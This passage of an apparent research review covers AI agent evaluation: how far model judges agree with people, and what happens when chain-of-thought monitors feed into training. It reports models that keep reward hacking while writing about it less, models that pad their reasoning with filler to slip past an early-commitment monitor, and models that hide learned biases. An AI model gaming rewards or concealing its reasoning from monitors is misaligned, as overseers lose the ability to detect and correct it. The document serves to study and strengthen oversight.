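A team could instead have people read every run the judge flags and a random sample of the rest, then estimate the rate from the readers' labels. The judge then only helps select which runs people read, so its mistakes make the estimate less certain but don't bias it.

Causal claims need still more evidence, because task difficulty can create a misleading correlation, as it did between long attempts and failure. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making them without an experiment or something close to one.

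### Whether the judge needs a judge

One objection to model judges is that they are also unvalidated surrogates. If a success rate can't be trusted because its grader makes mistakes, then a judge that reads transcripts needs its own grader, which needs another, without end. The money might be better spent on more tasks or more runs.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a named behaviour in a fixed piece of text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. A model can therefore competently judge work that it couldn't do reliably itself. They also consider reading the logs cheaper than running more attempts, because the judge reads each transcript only a few times.

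The best evidence for this reply comes from narrow questions. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no checklists for research tasks, with questions such as whether the agent had used a code interpreter to add up some points. GPT-4.1 answered only 53.3% of 15 tasks from the GAIA benchmark correctly, but as a judge it agreed with people on 95.6% of the checklist questions for those tasks. By GPT-4.1's count, about 69% of the answers were yes, so a judge that always said yes would have agreed with people much less often. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports similar agreement, 95.7%, on specific criteria for phone agents.

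Some of Gritta and colleagues' other results count against the reply. The models that did better as agents generally also did better as judges, so the two abilities aren't independent. When judging five new tasks, o3-mini agreed with people only 74.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% for GPT-4.1, though some of o3-mini's answers were also in the wrong format.

A model judge's verdicts are also harder to trust when it has to work out the right answer itself. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were faulty, which required them to interpret the airline's policy. Measured against the researchers' own list of 25 faulty tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35, with 92% recall and 66% precision, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with 96% recall and 73% precision. This was good enough to help people search for faults, but the judges' counts would have greatly overstated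 the number. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 judge made only one known mistake in spotting cheating on clear-cut programming puzzles, but predicts that judges will do worse on larger projects.

Human labels can stop the regress, but collecting them is slow. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took about 20 minutes to check the criticisms of each τ-bench attempt, so checking 400 attempts would take about 133 hours. People are also imperfect graders. In the web and phone studies, human graders agreed with one another on success only 88 to 89% of the time before discussion, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge that disagrees with them is wrong.

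Agreement on single attempts also shows only the output level of validity in Schultzberg's scheme. Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges ranked agents as people did. Their most accurate judge had a rank correlation of 0.97 with people over 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. But the success rates in that comparison ranged from 14% to 89%, and the judge's estimates were off by an average of 6.4 points. That is accurate enough to separate a poor agent from a good one, but the judge could easily miss a 2-point gain from an update unless it made nearly the same errors on both versions.

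## What happens when a process measure is used in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A developer whose judge can spot rule-breaking can try to reduce it by subtracting from the reward for each violation the judge finds. However, when Google accidentally did something similar, the model wrote about its shortcuts less but apparently took no fewer of them.

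### Google's accident

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a pass without doing the task) was mistakenly applied to this reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

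| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes in frequency, so the 61% does not mean that 61% of the shortcuts disappeared. The last row shows a share of the hacks, not of all attempts. At the end of training, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks.

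Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, a fall of only 10%, while the number of hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Hacking-related terms fell much more than 10%, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention, or used such terms less in honest attempts. A team that tracked only the wording would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

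This was a small training run, not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in suspicious features, since models often find more loopholes as training continues. The count of silent hacks also depends on identifying hacks correctly. An honest solution mistaken for a hack would count as a silent one, because the model would have no hack to disclose.

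### Why the writing changed first

In a hypothetical training setup, a pass earns 1 point, and reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses 0.5. Honest work passes only 20% of the time because the task is hard, but the shortcut always passes. An agent therefore averages 0.2 points for honest work, 0.5 for taking the shortcut and mentioning it, and 1 for taking it without mentioning it.

| What the model does | Average reward |
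|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty to 0.9 would make an openly discussed shortcut worth less than honest work, but a silent one would still earn 1 point. Silence is also easier to learn, because the model only has to leave out a sentence, whereas it may need a new skill to pass honestly more often. Training can therefore remove the wording without preventing the shortcut.

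Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

OpenAI researchers had reported the same general problem in March 2025. When they penalised a model for signs of cheating that a monitor found in its reasoning, those signs could disappear faster than the cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites this result and tests whether a less direct measure would work better.

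### A measure that fell to zero

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on short programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem and was rewarded for passing it. It could cheat by writing code that just returned the answer this test expected. The researchers used other, hidden tests only to find out what the model had learned.

One penalty depended on how early the model settled on its answer. The researchers cut off its reasoning after the first quarter and had a frozen copy of the model write the code four times from there. If three of the four versions matched the code the model eventually wrote, the attempt scored 0.75. A high score was suspicious because a model that copies the expected answer can do so immediately. A second penalty combined the results of the same test at five points in the reasoning.

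Before training, both scores were somewhat useful for telling hacks from honest attempts. When a random hack was compared with a random honest attempt, the hack got the more suspicious score 73% of the time on one measure and 75% on the other. Zhou and Tao then trained three copies of the model against each score, changing only the random seed.

| | Median suspicion score after training | Attempts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one |
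|---|---|---|
| No penalty (one run) | 1 | 98.4% |
| Penalty at one point | 0 in all three runs | 9.4%, 13.3% and 93.0% |
| Penalty at five points | 0 in all three runs | 15.6%, 88.3% and 93.8% |

A median score of zero could therefore occur in a run with very little hacking or in one with almost nothing but hacking. In the runs with a high hacking rate, the model had learned to start with generic planning and filler, which delayed the copied answer until after the early cut. With the single-point penalty, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

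Three of the six penalised runs ended with far less hacking than the run without a penalty. But three runs per penalty are too few to show that either penalty helps. Zhou and Tao also don't claim that the models from those three runs were under control, since hacking took over at different times in different runs and might have done so later in these. Some of the remaining failures on hidden tests may have been unintentional bugs rather than hacking.

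Training against a monitor can work. Zhou and Tao cite a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models became honest when the penalty for detection was large enough and a second penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Zhou and Tao used a weak version of that second penalty, so their results come from conditions in which hacking is common.

### When rewarding steps helps

Rewarding steps is more promising when the steps are the work itself, as in a formal proof, where a program can check whether each line follows from the earlier ones. If a model leaves out a false line, the proof will have a gap and the checker will reject it. In a coding task, however, a model can leave "I'll copy the answer from the test" out of its written reasoning and its code will still pass the visible test.

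Even with a perfect proof checker, a model that earned a point for every valid line could fill pages with true but useless statements. The reward has to depend on finishing the proof or making progress towards it.

A score based on where objects are has a similar advantage, because a robot can't improve its position by describing it. SPECTRA, the precision score described earlier, responds to the motion itself. When Genua and colleagues made a simulated robot roll a peg by 45 degrees on the way to the hole and straighten it before insertion, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.56. Their policies for a real robot also did better when trained on the highest-scoring recordings instead of randomly chosen ones.

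That is encouraging, but the people who made the recordings had no reason to exploit the score's weaknesses, because nobody was yet using it to choose between recordings. Genua and colleagues plan to use SPECTRA as a reward during training, where a robot could find those weaknesses by trial and error. For example, the score depends on the average cost per moment, so a robot might raise its score after a mistake by waiting. If the mistake had a cost of 4 in each of 10 moments out of 40, the robot's average cost would be 1 and its score 0.61. Holding still for another 160 moments at no cost would lower the average to 0.2 and raise the score to 0.90.

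Learned progress scores, which estimate from video how far a task has advanced, have the same advantage over a robot's own account. Genua and colleagues cite *Robometer* (2026), which uses such scores to train policies and to filter demonstrations. A policy trained this way might still learn movements that the scoring model wrongly scores as progress.

A process measure is safer to train on if the system can't produce evidence of a step without taking it. But the step also has to bring about the result people want. A log can prove that a coding agent ran tests, but when researchers prompted GPT-5.2 to write many more tests, it solved no more tasks. Similarly, the heart monitors in CAST correctly recorded that the drugs had suppressed extra beats, but suppressing them did not save lives.

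### Keeping some measures in reserve

Zhou and Tao could tell their runs apart because they had kept the hidden tests out of the reward. If they had added those tests to the reward, copying the answer to the one visible test would no longer have earned a pass, but they would have needed new tests to check whether the model had found another way to cheat.

Companies can also let people and monitors read a model's written reasoning but hide it from the graders that set rewards. Google gives its accident as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for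 Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes were affected, 100 random episodes would include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected sample. Developers could also change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculative.

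The larger drawback is that developers can't train directly on what a reserved measure reveals. Suppose a team reads an agent's reasoning and finds that the agent is copying answers from the tests. Penalising the sentences that mention copying would be quick, but the team would lose a way to detect it. The team can instead fix the tests, which takes longer, and then read the reasoning again to see whether the copying has stopped.

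A reserved measure can also lose its value if a team uses it to choose between versions of an agent, even if it is never part of the reward. If a team trains twenty versions and releases the one whose reasoning contains the fewest signs of cheating, it may have picked the version that cheats least or the one that mentions cheating least. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may favour misbehaviour that is harder to detect. A team can reduce this risk by using the reserved measure rarely and choosing between versions on other grounds.

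Hiding the reasoning from graders may not keep it informative either. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which rewarding a model only for its outputs also led it to obscure its reasoning, and this carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and Ryan of Redwood Research suspects a similar effect. He thinks the models don't clearly separate reasoning from output, so training on the output changes both. He doesn't think the accidents were the main cause.

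A model may also learn a behaviour without ever writing about it. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the biases but rarely gave nationality or gender as a reason.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Developers who avoid training on written reasoning so that they can use it for monitoring therefore also need checks that don't rely on it, such as hidden tests or records of which files an agent opened.
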